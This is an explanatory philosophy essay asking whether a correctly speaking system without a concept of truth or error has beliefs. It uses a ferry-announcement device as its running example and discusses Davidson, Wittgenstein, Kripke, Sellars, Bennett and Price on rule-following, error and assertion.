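# Can a system that speaks correctly, but has no notion of truth or error, have beliefs?

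## The question and an example

A belief is the state of taking something to be so. A passenger who believes that the ferry leaves at 9:40 is right if it leaves then and wrong if it doesn't. People mostly find out what others believe by listening to them. This works well enough, since someone who answers questions about ferries correctly all day has beliefs about ferries. It is less reliable with a talking machine, a parrot, or a small child repeating a sentence heard at dinner. Each can say the right words but may have no idea that words can be true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether such a speaker believes anything, largely because they disagree about what a belief is.

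Language models (neural networks that learn to predict text and are usually trained further to answer and act as their developers want) have made the dispute more pressing. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, write that most of the classic literature would count thermostats and chess computers as believers only on undemanding theories of belief, or only in a borrowed sense. They think language models might qualify under more of the theories if their inner representations are complex enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines whether attributing beliefs to a model helps to predict what it will do, and leaves open what would justify using the word "belief".

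### Belief, proposition, truth conditions

In philosophy, the word "believe" doesn't suggest doubt, as "I believe so" often does in conversation, or something like faith, as "I believe in it" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can also believe something without thinking about it at the time. The passenger still believes that the ferry leaves at 9:40 while reading the newspaper.

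A proposition is something that a person can believe or say, and that can be true or false. "The ferry leaves at 9:40" and its German translation are two sentences that express the same proposition. People can take different attitudes to it. One passenger believes that the ferry leaves at 9:40, another hopes it does, and a third doubts it because of the weather. Unlike a hope or desire, a belief is mistaken if the proposition is false. If the ferry leaves before 9:40, a passenger who wanted it to leave at 9:40 is disappointed but has not made a mistake.

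The truth conditions of a sentence or a belief are how things would have to be for it to be true. A person can know these conditions and have no opinion on whether they are met. In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the American philosopher Donald Davidson gives the example of rain in Perth, Australia, on 1 May 1912. He understood what would have to be the case for it to have rained there that day, but neither believed nor disbelieved that it had. Understanding a proposition is therefore different from believing it, and a speaker who uses the right words might lack the understanding or the belief.

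### The announcer

Suppose that a ferry port installs a device that announces departures over the loudspeakers and answers passengers' questions. It comes in three versions.

Version 1 holds a timetable. Each row gives a destination, a time and a berth. A fixed rule puts the entries into the gaps of a sentence, and other rules match a passenger's question to a row. On an ordinary day, everything it announces is true and relevant. One morning in May, the summer sailings begin, but nobody has loaded the summer timetable. The ferry to the island of Holm now leaves at 9:25, but Version 1 keeps announcing 9:40 until a member of staff notices.

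Version 2 has the same table and rules, plus a sensor at each berth that registers when a ferry casts off. When the sensor and the table conflict, an additional rule replaces the table's entry with the sensor's time, without keeping a record of the old entry. A passenger who asks about the Holm ferry a minute after it has gone hears that it left at 9:25, and the next morning's announcement also gives 9:25. If a gull trips the sensor at 9:10, the same rule writes 9:10 into the table.

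Version 3 makes the same correction and explains it. "I told you that the Holm ferry would leave at 9:40. That was wrong; it left at 9:25. I was using the winter timetable. The afternoon times come from the same sheet, so don't rely on them until I have checked, and the bus I suggested on Holm won't connect either." When the gull lands on the sensor, version 3 can conclude that the sensor is wrong and the table is right, because the ferry is still taking on cars. Version 2 always corrects the table to match the sensor, whereas version 3 treats both as sources that may be wrong about the ferry.

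### Three grades of error

All three versions put out a false sentence on that morning in May. They differ in what the falsehood is to the device.

Version 1 makes an error only from an observer's point of view. Passengers on the quay can see that 9:40 is wrong, but nothing in the device registers the error. Davidson imagines a robot built to survive in hostile country, with sensors, defences and a capacity to learn. He grants that the robot could make mistakes, but "only from our point of view", because the purpose it fails to serve is its designers'. He judges living things by the same standard. In his view, an earthworm that eats poison has responded to a stimulus and has not mistaken the poison for food.

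Version 2 has some sensitivity to error, meaning a capacity to detect and correct its own wrong states or outputs. This capacity comes in degrees: a port could add cameras, tide gauges and a second sensor to guard against gulls, and each would let the device catch errors that it now misses. But only a difference between two times triggers the correction in version 2, and the rule that resolves it would run the same way if the numbers were prices.

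A concept of error is the understanding that one's beliefs may be false, because their truth does not depend on one's holding them. Anyone who has this concept also has some grasp of truth, since they understand that things might not be as they believe. Davidson's *Rational Animals* (1982) has an example that separates this understanding from mere correction. I believe there is a coin in my pocket, but I empty the pocket and find no coin. I might simply stop believing in the coin. On Davidson's account, to be surprised I must also be aware of a contrast between what I believed before and what I believe now, and so come to think that my earlier belief was false. Version 2 does the equivalent of dropping the belief about the coin, while version 3 speaks the way someone who had noticed the contrast would.

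The line between correction and a concept of error is open to dispute. In *Davidson on Believers* (2015), Adina Roskies distinguishes several meanings of "having the concept of belief". The most demanding requires the ability to attribute false beliefs to other people and to recognise the circumstances that would produce them. The least demanding, which is close to the concept of error as defined here, requires only an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies sets a low standard for that understanding. An infant may already have it if it compares what it expected behind a screen with what it sees there, and trusts what it sees over what it expected.

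By that measure version 2 might have it too, since its sensor always overrides its table. That seems too generous, because a system can overwrite one number with another without grasping that either is about a ferry. Roskies's infant does more than overwrite. It stares longer at the unexpected scene, and a defender of the low bar could say that this is the difference. But then the infant qualifies because of whatever causes the longer stare, and the comparison alone is not enough.

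An engineer could produce everything version 3 says with a template that responds to any conflict by playing an apology, naming the file that the entry came from, and listing the other entries from that file. A device's talk of having been wrong is evidence that it has a concept of error, and the evidence is stronger if the device also handles cases that no template designer foresaw, as with the gull. But this evidence still consists of correct speech, and how much correct speech can establish is the point at issue. In what follows, "version 3" means an announcer that understands what it says about error, and a device that only plays the template counts as version 2 with a longer script.

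### What "suffices" means

Correct speech suffices for belief if everything that speaks correctly has beliefs. A concept of truth is necessary for belief if nothing has beliefs without one. These are claims of different shapes, and they fail in different ways. A single speaker who gets the words right and believes nothing would refute the claim that correct speech suffices, whereas any number of speakers who do have beliefs would leave it unproved. (Nobody need hold that correct speech is necessary. A Muscovite in 1937 could think Stalin's purges wrong and never say so.)

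A speaker can produce a run of correct sentences without believing what they express. Suppose the port hires a clerk who knows no German to read the German announcements from a phonetic script. The clerk speaks correctly all morning but doesn't believe the announcements, having no idea what they mean. This clerk has plenty of other beliefs, though, and couldn't answer a passenger's question in German. The case is harder when a speaker also answers new questions correctly and it is unclear whether that speaker has any beliefs at all.

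Davidson's claim that belief requires a concept of truth bears on that case through a short argument.

1. Whatever has beliefs has a concept of truth.
2. The announcer in versions 1 and 2 speaks correctly and has no concept of truth.
3. So the announcer in those versions has no beliefs, and correct speech does not suffice for belief.

The argument is valid, and its success depends almost entirely on the first line. Davidson also accepts the converse, that whatever grasps the concept of truth can think, so he would count version 3 as a thinker. Others reject the first line, or something very near it. Hans-Johann Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (2000), finds the claim that belief requires the concept of belief unconvincing, and Roskies argues that it fails on every reading that would also make belief depend on language. A dog can have a liver without having the concept of a liver.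 The disagreement is over whether something can likewise have beliefs without the concept of belief, or whether having a belief requires some idea of what a belief is.

Even if the critics are right that the first line is false, it does not follow that the announcer believes anything. Belief may require something else that the announcer lacks. One of several candidates is a will, which would let a speaker withhold or misstate what it believes.

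Another is contact with the things spoken about. Davidson raises it against the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Davidson objects that typed answers cannot show whether the machine means anything by its words. A programmer may have decided what the words stand for but given the machine only connections between words, in which case the machine would mean nothing by the sentences it produces, even though they have a meaning. Adding a sensor may not be enough. Davidson describes a computer rigged to produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range, though it has no history of dealings with dogs, and sees no reason to think that it means anything either. Version 2 is in much the same position, because its sensor ties one kind of entry to real departures, while "Holm"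 and "ferry" connect only with other entries in the table.

A third candidate is a large enough stock of other beliefs. Davidson gives an example much like the announcer: a computer that tells travellers when the Tuesday morning flight from Turin to London departs. He says the computer does not itself know the departure time, because it has no idea what flights are, where Turin is, or even that Tuesday is a day of the week. Someone could add those facts, and Davidson sees no objection in principle to adding everything else a thinker needs. Until then, as he puts it, the computer contains a representation of the information but does not have the information.

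Much current work in cognitive science instead describes belief by what it does: evidence typically produces and revises it, it guides action, and it serves as a premise in reasoning. Mandelbaum and Ballarini present this as a widely shared view, and it doesn't mention a concept of truth. Version 1 still does badly on this test. No departure changes its table, even one that everyone on the quay can see, and the table's entries lead only to announcements. Version 2 responds to only one kind of evidence. Version 3 also draws conclusions about the afternoon sailings and the bus. On this description, the versions differ in how close they come to having beliefs, and anyone who thinks version 2 is close enough has to explain why a single sensor makes the difference.

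### Knowledge, understanding and consciousness

Whether the announcer has beliefs is a separate question from whether it has knowledge or whether passengers can learn from it. Most philosophers treat knowledge as a kind of belief, on the traditional analysis a belief that is true and justified. So even if the announcer does not know when the ferry leaves, it might still have a belief about the departure time that is false, or true only by luck. Passengers can learn the time by listening to the announcer, but that does not show that it has beliefs, because they could also learn it from a printed sheet, which nobody thinks has beliefs.

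Understanding is harder to separate from belief, because it seems that one cannot believe a proposition without some grasp of it. That grasp can come gradually. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Daniel Dennett's example, developed by Robert Stalnaker, of a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before understanding what a doctor is. The child says the correct words from the start and clearly has the belief by adulthood. Stalnaker suggests that somewhere in between, the child is best described as half believing it. If that is right, the question about the announcer may not have a yes-or-no answer for every version an engineer could build.

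People keep most of their beliefs while they sleep, so a belief does not have to be conscious at any given moment. Whether something that is never conscious could have beliefs is a separate question, and some accounts of belief settle it by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Declan Smithies for the view that to believe something is to feel conviction about it, or to be disposed to feel it. On that account, no version of the announcer has beliefs if it cannot feel anything, however well it handles its mistakes.

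## Conforming to a rule and following one

Version 1 of the announcer did what its rules required on the May morning when it gave the wrong time for the Holm ferry. It took the entry from the Holm row and put it into the gap in the sentence. A planet also moves as Kepler's laws require, but no one thinks the laws guide it. To conform to a rule is to behave as the rule requires, whether or not the rule plays any part in producing the behaviour. Following a rule also requires that the rule guide the follower, so that some of the follower's own acts count as breaking it. A clerk who reads out the wrong row has made a mistake, and the timetable stays as it is, whereas if a planet left its predicted path, astronomers would conclude that they had the law wrong or had overlooked another planet.

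The difference matters for belief because it bears on whether a speaker means anything by its words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) compares meaning something by a word with following a rule. Someone who means blue by "blue" applies the word correctly to an American postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato. Similarly, someone who is adding 2 continues 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 correctly with 12 and incorrectly with 13. If the announcer merely conforms to the rules for the word "ferry", it may mean nothing by the word. We could then learn nothing about what it believes from its sentences, even if many of them were true.

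### Reading machines

Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, examines the difference through reading aloud. He counts any rendering of written marks into speech as reading, whether or not the reader understands them, so the port's clerk who pronounces German from a phonetic script is reading. A practised reader can do this while thinking of something else, and be unable to say afterwards what the text was about. A beginner may pronounce the same word correctly because he has guessed it from the context or knows the passage by heart, and his teacher says that he isn't really reading. Wittgenstein points out that, for any single word, the same thing may pass through the consciousness of both readers, though we are inclined to say that something different goes on in their minds. Sensations don't settle the matter either. He imagines a fluent reader who has taken a drug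 and reads an unfamiliar text aloud with the feeling of reciting from memory. That feeling would be an odd reason to deny that this person is reading.

He then imagines a trainer who turns people, or other creatures, into reading machines. The trainer shows a new pupil a word, and the pupil makes a sound that happens to be roughly right. A bystander says that the pupil is reading, but the trainer says it was an accident. The pupil keeps getting later words right, until the trainer agrees that he can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the pupil read that first word unless someone stipulates an answer, for instance that the first word a person reads is the first in a run of fifty correct ones. The question does have an answer for a machine that turns marks into sounds, like a pianola, because the machine began to read when somebody connected certain parts with wires.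 The change in the pupil was a change in his behaviour, and one word is too little behaviour to show it.

These remarks support the announcer's case more than one might expect, since Version 1 has produced far more than fifty correct announcements in a row and its wiring is in order. One objection is that a real reader's brain contains connections of a special kind. Wittgenstein answers that we know little about such connections and insist on them because we find that form of explanation convincing. A neurologist could say more about them today than in the 1940s, but would still have to identify readers' brains by seeing who can read. The reading examples lack a pupil who has been right for a long time and then goes wrong.

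### The pupil who went on from 1000

In Wittgenstein's example, a teacher trains a pupil to write series of numbers to order. At the order "+2", the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and he gets every exercise right up to 1000. When the teacher has him continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him to look at what he has done, but he sees nothing wrong. He thought he was meant to do it this way, and he says he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because they fit both what he is doing and what the teacher wanted. His error is systematic. He seems to understand the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000.

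The teacher may protest that she meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000, and knew it when she gave the order. Wittgenstein doesn't dispute this, but he denies that in meaning the order, her mind had already run through the whole series, so that the pupil only had to trace it. She need not have thought of the step to 1002 at the time, and she certainly didn't think of the step from 100,034 to 100,036. Her "I already knew" means something like "If someone had asked me, I would have said 1002".

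A fuller instruction would not help her. The pupil can also take "Write down the next number but one" in his own way, along with any explanation of it. If a rule guides people only through an interpretation, then whatever they do fits the rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another, "and so there would be neither accord nor conflict here". Wittgenstein thinks this result comes from a misunderstanding. There has to be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and it shows in what people call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. In his example of a signpost, training explains only how walkers came to turn where it points. For anyone to go by a signpost, there must be a custom of using signposts. He also thinks there could not have been only one occasion in all of history on which only one person obeyed a rule.

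He concludes from this that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. The pupil thinks he is adding 2, but he isn't. If thinking so were enough, nothing he wrote could be wrong, and the order would not have constrained him. So the standard must be independent of the follower's opinion. This leaves open whether the follower must have an opinion at all. Version 1, which has no view of its own performance, easily meets the first requirement.

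Wittgenstein's remark about machines shows more clearly what version 1 lacks. He notes that people use a machine, or a drawing of one, to stand for a particular way of moving, as if its parts could move in no other way. They forget that real parts can bend, break off or melt. Suppose a fault in version 1's memory makes it announce a ferry for 9:70. The engineers call this a malfunction because they compare the device with its specification. But the hardware has changed state exactly as its damaged condition made it, and someone who had only the device to study could describe it, faults included, as conforming perfectly to an odder rule. The announcement is an error relative to the rule that the engineers, as observers, hold the device to.

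### Mistakes and who can point them out

The British philosopher Peter Winch centred *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) on the link between rules and mistakes. Philip Pettit reconstructs his argument in *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science* (2000). To think of Mount Everest as a mountain, a mind must be able to recognise Everest as the same thing on different occasions, and mountains in different places as things of the same kind. This requires rules for what counts as the same. The mind must also be able to sort things wrongly, because otherwise sorting them correctly would be no achievement and would not connect the mind to anything. Following a rule is therefore, in Winch's words, "logically inseparable from the notion of making a mistake".

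A person can follow a rule without being able to state it. Winch borrows an argument from Wittgenstein that if following a rule always meant applying a formula, one would need a second formula for how to apply the first, and so on without end. He connects this with Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise, in which the Tortoise won't draw a conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows, and then wants a further premise for the enlarged argument. Someone can reason from "if it is foggy, the ferry is late" and "it is foggy" to "the ferry is late" without ever having heard of a rule of inference. Winch's test for whether a person is following a rule is whether it makes sense to distinguish a right and a wrong way of doing what they are doing.

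On its own, that test is too easy. It makes sense to distinguish right from wrong announcements, but also right from wrong readings on a bathroom scale. Winch asks for more when he explains where the standard comes from. If it were entirely up to me whether I had used a word correctly, I couldn't use it incorrectly, so other people must be able to point out my mistakes, and I must take their reactions as a sign that I may have made one. The pupil at 1000 does better by this standard than the announcer. He is stubborn, but he answers the teacher's complaint and defends himself, while a passenger who shouts at version 1 that the ferry has gone has no effect on it.

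Pettit accepts the link between rules and error but thinks Winch is too quick to conclude that other people are indispensable. A solitary person might learn that some conditions, such as fatigue or bad light, do not favour good judgement, and might come to treat judgements made in them as possibly wrong. Pettit sees nothing in Winch that rules this out, although he believes that among human beings other people in fact provide the checks. Whether the check comes from a neighbour or from a second look, the person following the rule has to treat it as a check on a judgement that could be wrong.

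### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke turned the story of the pupil into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes his own description of it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", and it is usual to keep the two apart. Kripke's example is a made-up arithmetical function, quaddition or "quus", for which Ted Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the definition:

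- x quus y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57
- x quus y = 5, in every other case

So 20 quus 30 is 50, and 56 quus 56 is 112, the same as with plus. But 68 quus 57 is 5, whereas 68 plus 57 is 125. Suppose a woman has never added a number greater than 56. If she has, we can use a larger number in the example, since, as Henry Jackman notes in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, there must be some number larger than any she has added. She works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that to use "plus" as she always has, she should have said 5, because until now she meant quus by it.

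The sceptic is disputing which function she meant, not her arithmetic, and every sum she has ever done is consistent with both functions. Her memory isn't in question either, since the sceptic allows her perfect access to everything she has done and everything that has gone through her mind. She never told herself that 68 + 57 was to be 125. She may say that she learned a general method of putting two heaps together and counting the result. But she has applied "count" to only a limited number of heaps, so the sceptic can give that word a deviant meaning too. If no fact about her past determined that she meant plus, no fact about her present does either, since tomorrow the sceptic can say the same about today.

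The sceptic's argument also threatens belief. The belief that the ferry is in its berth fits only some states of affairs, just as an order to add 2 fits only some continuations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Paul Boghossian's observation that the argument relies only on the fact that something has content, so it works as well against thoughts as against words. If it succeeded, people would be no better off than the announcer. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". Speaking for Wittgenstein as he interpreted him, he proposed conceding that the facts the sceptic asks for don't exist while still defending the ordinary practice of saying what people mean.

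### Can dispositions settle it?

The woman's obvious reply is that she meant plus because she would have answered 125 if anyone had asked her for 68 + 57. This reply appeals to a disposition, a tendency to act, react or feel in certain ways under certain conditions, which she can have even if nothing has yet triggered it. Andrea Guardo, in *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, counts three arguments that Kripke brings against this reply: that dispositions cover only finitely many cases, that they include dispositions to make mistakes, and that they describe what people will say rather than what they should say.

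Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it agrees with plus for every pair of numbers she can add and yields 5 for all other pairs. Her dispositions fit the new quus just as well as they fit plus. Kripke says, in a passage discussed in *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument*, that the totality of a person's dispositions is finite. He needs only the weaker claim that they cover a limited part of the addition table.

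As for mistakes, suppose the woman's brother often forgets to carry. Asked for 68 + 57, he adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes down the 5, forgets the 1, adds 6 and 5 to get 11, and answers 115. If his dispositions determine what he means, then by "plus" he means a function for which 115 is the right answer, and he has made no mistake. On the simple theory, every regular mistake is a correct calculation of some other function, so he cannot have meant plus and got it wrong.

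Kripke's remaining complaint is that the relation between what someone means and what they go on to say is "normative, not descriptive". If she means plus, she ought to answer 125, whether or not she does. This complaint is the most disputed of the three. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and others accept that meaning makes answers correct or incorrect, but deny that this alone obliges anyone to give the correct ones. If they are right, a theory of meaning needs no account of obligation, though it must still distinguish the brother's answer from a correct one.

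The main dispositionalist reply is to idealise, so that what a person means depends on what they would say with unlimited time, memory and attention. Scientists reason in this way about frictionless planes, and a lump of salt is soluble even if it never touches water. But it is hard to say which conditions are ideal without already knowing what the person means. If ideal conditions are those in which the woman gives the sum, the dispositionalist has assumed that she means plus, and the sceptic can propose other ideal conditions in which she gives 5. *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* discusses this charge of circularity.

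Dispositionalists can avoid some of the trouble by starting from small steps. Anyone who has learned to add in columns is disposed to give the sum of any two digits, to carry when necessary, and to move one column to the left and do the same again. These few dispositions yield 125 for 68 and 57, and together they fix an answer even for numbers too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. The sceptic then has to say that "do the same again" meant "again, as far as the billionth column". That is still possible, but it leaves much less to be sceptical about. People are also disposed to check their answers. When the brother is shown two piles of counters, he withdraws 115 and says 125, and a theorist can take the answer he settles on as showing what he meant. But some people settle on wrong answers. The pupil at 1000 never withdraws anything, so a dispositionalist would have to say that he meant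 something else by "+2" all along, which is close to what Wittgenstein suggests about him.

These points would not satisfy a determined sceptic, but they make it plausible that someone who means plus and makes mistakes differs from someone who means another function largely in how they respond when something goes wrong. We have no grounds for drawing that distinction in a speaker with no tendency to withdraw anything, such as Version 1. Version 2 withdraws a departure time when the sensor reading conflicts with it, but has nothing comparable for its use of "ferry" or "departs".

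### Rules that shape speech unseen

A child learning to talk can't be following rules that someone has explained to it, since it would need a language to understand them. But its speech doesn't fit the rules by accident either. Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, a blog post, quotes the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's 1974 account of this middle case, which he called "pattern-governed behavior". Such behaviour shows a pattern because something has reinforced the tendency to fit it and extinguished the tendency to depart from it, not because whoever produces the behaviour intends to show the pattern.

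When a child learning the word "blue" says it of the sky, her parents smile and repeat it. When she says it of a tomato, they say "No, red". After some months she says "blue" of blue things and little else. She doesn't think of the rule, but her parents know it, and if it had been different, they would have smiled at different moments and she would speak differently. In this respect she is unlike a planet. The rule has helped to produce what she says, even though she does not represent it. Wittgenstein's living reading machines are in the same position until they learn what reading is.

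Sellars explains this kind of correctness by distinguishing rules about what someone ought to do from rules about how something ought to be. A clock, for example, ought to strike on the hour. It has no duties, and if it strikes late, its owner ought to have it repaired. But a late clock is incorrect in a way that a falling piece of chalk never is. The child's early words also ought to be a certain way, and at first her parents have to make sure that they are. Later she corrects her own words and her little brother's.

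Sellars's category fits the announcer fairly well, with engineers in place of parents, and on its face it also fits a neural network whose developers reward some outputs and not others. Correct speech can therefore depend on a rule that the speaker doesn't grasp. A speaker can meet the definition without being able to notice when it has broken the rule. Neither the clock nor the year-old child can notice this, though the child later learns to.

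### Bennett's honeybees

In *Rationality* (1964), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asked how much one would have to add to honeybees, which only conform to rules, before they followed them. By rationality he meant whatever sets humans sharply apart from other known species in intellectual capacity. He began with behaviour that is plainly not rational and added to it piece by piece, instead of starting with human talk and imagining parts of it missing. One advantage of this approach, Dennett explains in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, is that it discourages philosophers from looking into their own minds for the answer.

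A scout bee that has found food uses a waggle dance to show the rest of the hive where the food is. The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch had worked out how the dance correlates with the food's location. Bennett accepts that this correlation is unlike the one between shivering and being cold, because the dance looks conventional. But he argues that a convention involves having reasons, and that the bees have none. He therefore says that the dances conform to rules, but that the bees aren't guided by rules as people are when they talk.

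Bennett also argues that a creature can have a rule only if it can break it. Bees already dance wrongly now and then, but so far an odd dance is only an exception to a zoologist's generalisation. The zoologist can refine the generalisation to cover it, for example by adding that bees dance this way unless they are ill or the hive is too hot. Something in the hive must distinguish a breach from an exception, so Bennett imagines bees with a special performance he calls denial behaviour. A bee goes through it if and only if it has just watched a dance, or a flight following a dance, that it knows to be in breach of the rules. An observer describing these bees must now mention the rules twice, once to describe the dancing and again to say what the denials are about.

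Much depends on what "knows" means. Suppose the port adds a second loudspeaker that plays "Correction!" whenever the berth sensor and the latest announcement disagree. This looks like denial, but it seems to be just another regularity, no closer to having a rule than the announcements were. Bennett offers denial only as a necessary condition, and he goes on to give his bees dances about the past and the future, and about danger as well as food. All dances about food share one feature and all dances about the past share another, so a bee that knows the system can combine these features into a dance it has never seen.

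The denials must also be open to challenge. Dennett reports that if every denial counted, "a busy afternoon's work by a single irresponsible bee" could wipe out the hive's entire stock of reasons. The bees need a way to object that someone has given a bad reason for a claim. To do this, a bee must appreciate that a reason of a certain kind is always good or always bad, whatever the present case. Bennett concludes that the ordinary bee has no way of dealing with what is past or general. Its behaviour can suit the particular thing in front of it. A bee that rejected the report of a rich meadow because there was no nectar there yesterday, and because meadows never recover overnight, would be responding to a past fact and a general one, neither of which is contained in any present stimulus.

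Dennett admires this construction but thinks Bennett went wrong near the start, when he inferred from the bees' having no reasons that there are no reasons for what they do. On Dennett's view, trees, fungi and bacteria do things for reasons without having any reasons themselves. A healthy gazelle chased by a lion leaps high into the air as it runs. The leap shows the lion that this gazelle would be hard to catch, so the lion does better to chase another. Neither animal needs to understand this, because natural selection preserved the signal for what it achieves. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. Bee dances have one too, and it is communication. He adds that Bennett's strict line would imply that young children don't communicate, though they perform thousands of speech acts, or something close to them, before they clearly show that they have reasons for what they say.

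This seems right as a reply to the claim that bees do not communicate, but it gives less support to the claim that they follow rules. A free-floating rationale supplies a standard by which a dance can fail, as when it sends the hive to an empty field, but no bee has to be aware of the standard or respond to the failure as a failure. The bees' behavior is then pattern-governed in much the way Sellars described, except that natural selection shapes it rather than parents.

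Bennett's argument also doesn't show that ordinary bees believe nothing. He recalls in the *Preface of second edition of Rationality* (1986) that he started in 1963 by asking why an amoeba's oozing away from a drop of acid doesn't show that it thinks there is acid to the south. Many philosophers then held that belief requires language. Bennett writes that he never agreed. He argued that only general beliefs and beliefs about the past require it, because a creature without language could not manifest them. He withdrew the argument in 1976 and decided ten years later that he had done so too hastily. So a creature could lack rules, denials and words and still believe that there is food in front of it.

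The preface also singles out the idea that we should decide whether to credit a creature with a thought involving some concept partly by asking whether an observer needs that concept to describe when the creature's behaviour occurs. The idea was meant for creatures without language, but it gives a clear result for the announcer. An engineer doesn't need the concept of a departure to say when version 2 rewrites its table. "Whenever the sensor trips" is correct in every case, including the morning with the gull, when "whenever a ferry leaves" is wrong.

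### A misused word and a false statement

To mean plus and still get an answer wrong, the woman's brother must be able to treat his answers as things that can be wrong, by withdrawing them, defending them or checking them again. Winch and Bennett ask for something similar. This is a notion of incorrectness, but it may be a practical one. A four-year-old who shouts "You can't do that!" when her grandfather moves a rook diagonally has it for chess, whatever she understands about belief. A speaker to whom no use of a word could count as wrong doesn't follow rules for that word, even if its training has made every use correct.

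The rook's move, however, was illegal rather than false. In language, the two kinds of failure are easier to confuse because a single sentence can have either. Someone who answers "5" to "What is 68 plus 57?" has said something false if he means plus. If he means quus, his answer is true, but he has used the word "plus" for the wrong function. We have to know what he means by his words before we can say whether he is mistaken about numbers.

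Misusing a word and saying something false can also occur separately. On the May morning, version 1 broke no rule for the use of "Holm", "leaves" or "9:40", but its announcement was false because the sailings had changed. A clerk who is still learning English and confuses "Tuesday" with "Thursday" may tell a passenger that there is a ferry on Thursday, meaning Tuesday. She has used the wrong word, but if ferries run on both days, what she says and what she believes are both true.

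A language can have rules for using words even if nothing said in it is true or false. Near the beginning of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls out a word and the assistant brings that kind of stone. If the assistant brings a pillar when the builder calls "Slab!", he has made a mistake, and the builder can send him back for a slab. Both of them know what it is to make a mistake with a word, but neither has ever asserted anything, so nothing they have said could be false.

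## What assertion requires beyond correct words

If the builder's assistant learns to call back "No slabs left", his sentence can be false, because there may be a slab behind the shed. But to assert something is to put it forward as true, and people can utter false sentences without doing that. An actor who cries "The ferry is sinking!" on stage hasn't misinformed the audience, and a student who supposes, for the sake of a proof, that there is a largest prime number hasn't made a mistake. We can investigate what assertion takes by imagining speakers who have the right sentences but lack some part of what ordinary speakers do with them.

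### Speakers who differ but don't disagree

The philosopher Huw Price (2026), in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, returns to a community of such speakers that he had invented some twenty years earlier. He distinguishes three norms that people ordinarily apply to one another's assertions:

- Sincerity: it is wrong to say that the ferry leaves at 9:40 if one doesn't believe it.
- Justification by one's own lights: it is wrong to say so without adequate grounds, given the evidence one has. Price calls this warranted assertibility.
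- Truth: it is wrong to say so if the ferry doesn't leave at 9:40, however sincere one is and however good one's grounds are.

Price imagines speakers, whom he calls Mo'ans, who have norms of sincerity and justification but no norm of truth. They use sentences to voice their opinions, and he calls these utterances "merely opinionated assertions", or moas. People do something similar in ordinary talk when one walker says, "My own opinion is that it will rain," and the other replies, "Well, mine is that it won't." They mark these as opinions so that they can disagree without having to resolve the disagreement.

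Suppose that two Mo'ans, Ada and Bram, are planning to go to Holm. Ada has the winter timetable and says that the ferry leaves at 9:40. Bram has asked a sailor and says that it leaves at 9:25. Bram can check that Ada believes what she says and that she has good grounds for it, since the port printed the timetable and she has no reason to distrust it. Among the Mo'ans, an assertion can be wrong only if the speaker doesn't believe it or lacks grounds for it. Bram therefore can't fault what Ada said, although his opinion and hers can't both be true. Their opinions differ only in the way that two diners' orders do when one asks for fish and the other for lamb.

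Bram may still use what Ada says. He may think that someone with a timetable is worth listening to, and change his opinion as he might after looking at a barometer. But he would be treating her remark as evidence, and would have no reason to answer it.

The norm of truth changes the situation. If Bram holds that the ferry leaves at 9:25, he must now think that what Ada said is incorrect, even though he grants that she is sincere and has good grounds. Ada must think the same of him. Their difference now shows that somebody is at fault, which gives each of them a reason to object, offer evidence or look again. Price thinks that without this norm, conversation would be "a mere roll call of individual opinion".

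### Rorty's reply

Price was arguing against the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who held that the distinction between truth and justification makes no difference to what anyone decides to do, and so should make none to philosophy. On Rorty's view, if Ada wonders whether her opinion is true, all she can do is examine her reasons for it. Rorty denied that truth is a norm or a goal of inquiry, but as Knowles (2026) explains, he did not define truth as justification or usefulness, and thought attempts to do so were futile. Price replied that the distinction affects how people treat one another. Bram, for example, criticises a speaker whose reasons he can't fault, which a Mo'an would never do.

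Rorty replied that there could be no Mo'ans. If they never tried to correct one another or get others to make the same noise, someone working out their language from their behaviour alone would have no reason to take their noises for assertions. He thought that language can't develop very far without cooperation on shared projects. He also doubted that the Mo'ans could keep the norm of justification. To justify an opinion by one's own standards, he argued, one must know what it is to justify it by other people's. Ada learned what counts as a good reason partly by having other people reject her bad ones. Monologues like those of the Mo'ans could occur only in a small part of a society where people mostly argue.

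Price was happy to agree that nothing may count as assertion without the norm of truth. That would mean the norm makes an enormous difference to behaviour, which is what he set out to show. He thinks we can learn from a thought experiment even if it leads to something impossible, provided we notice why.

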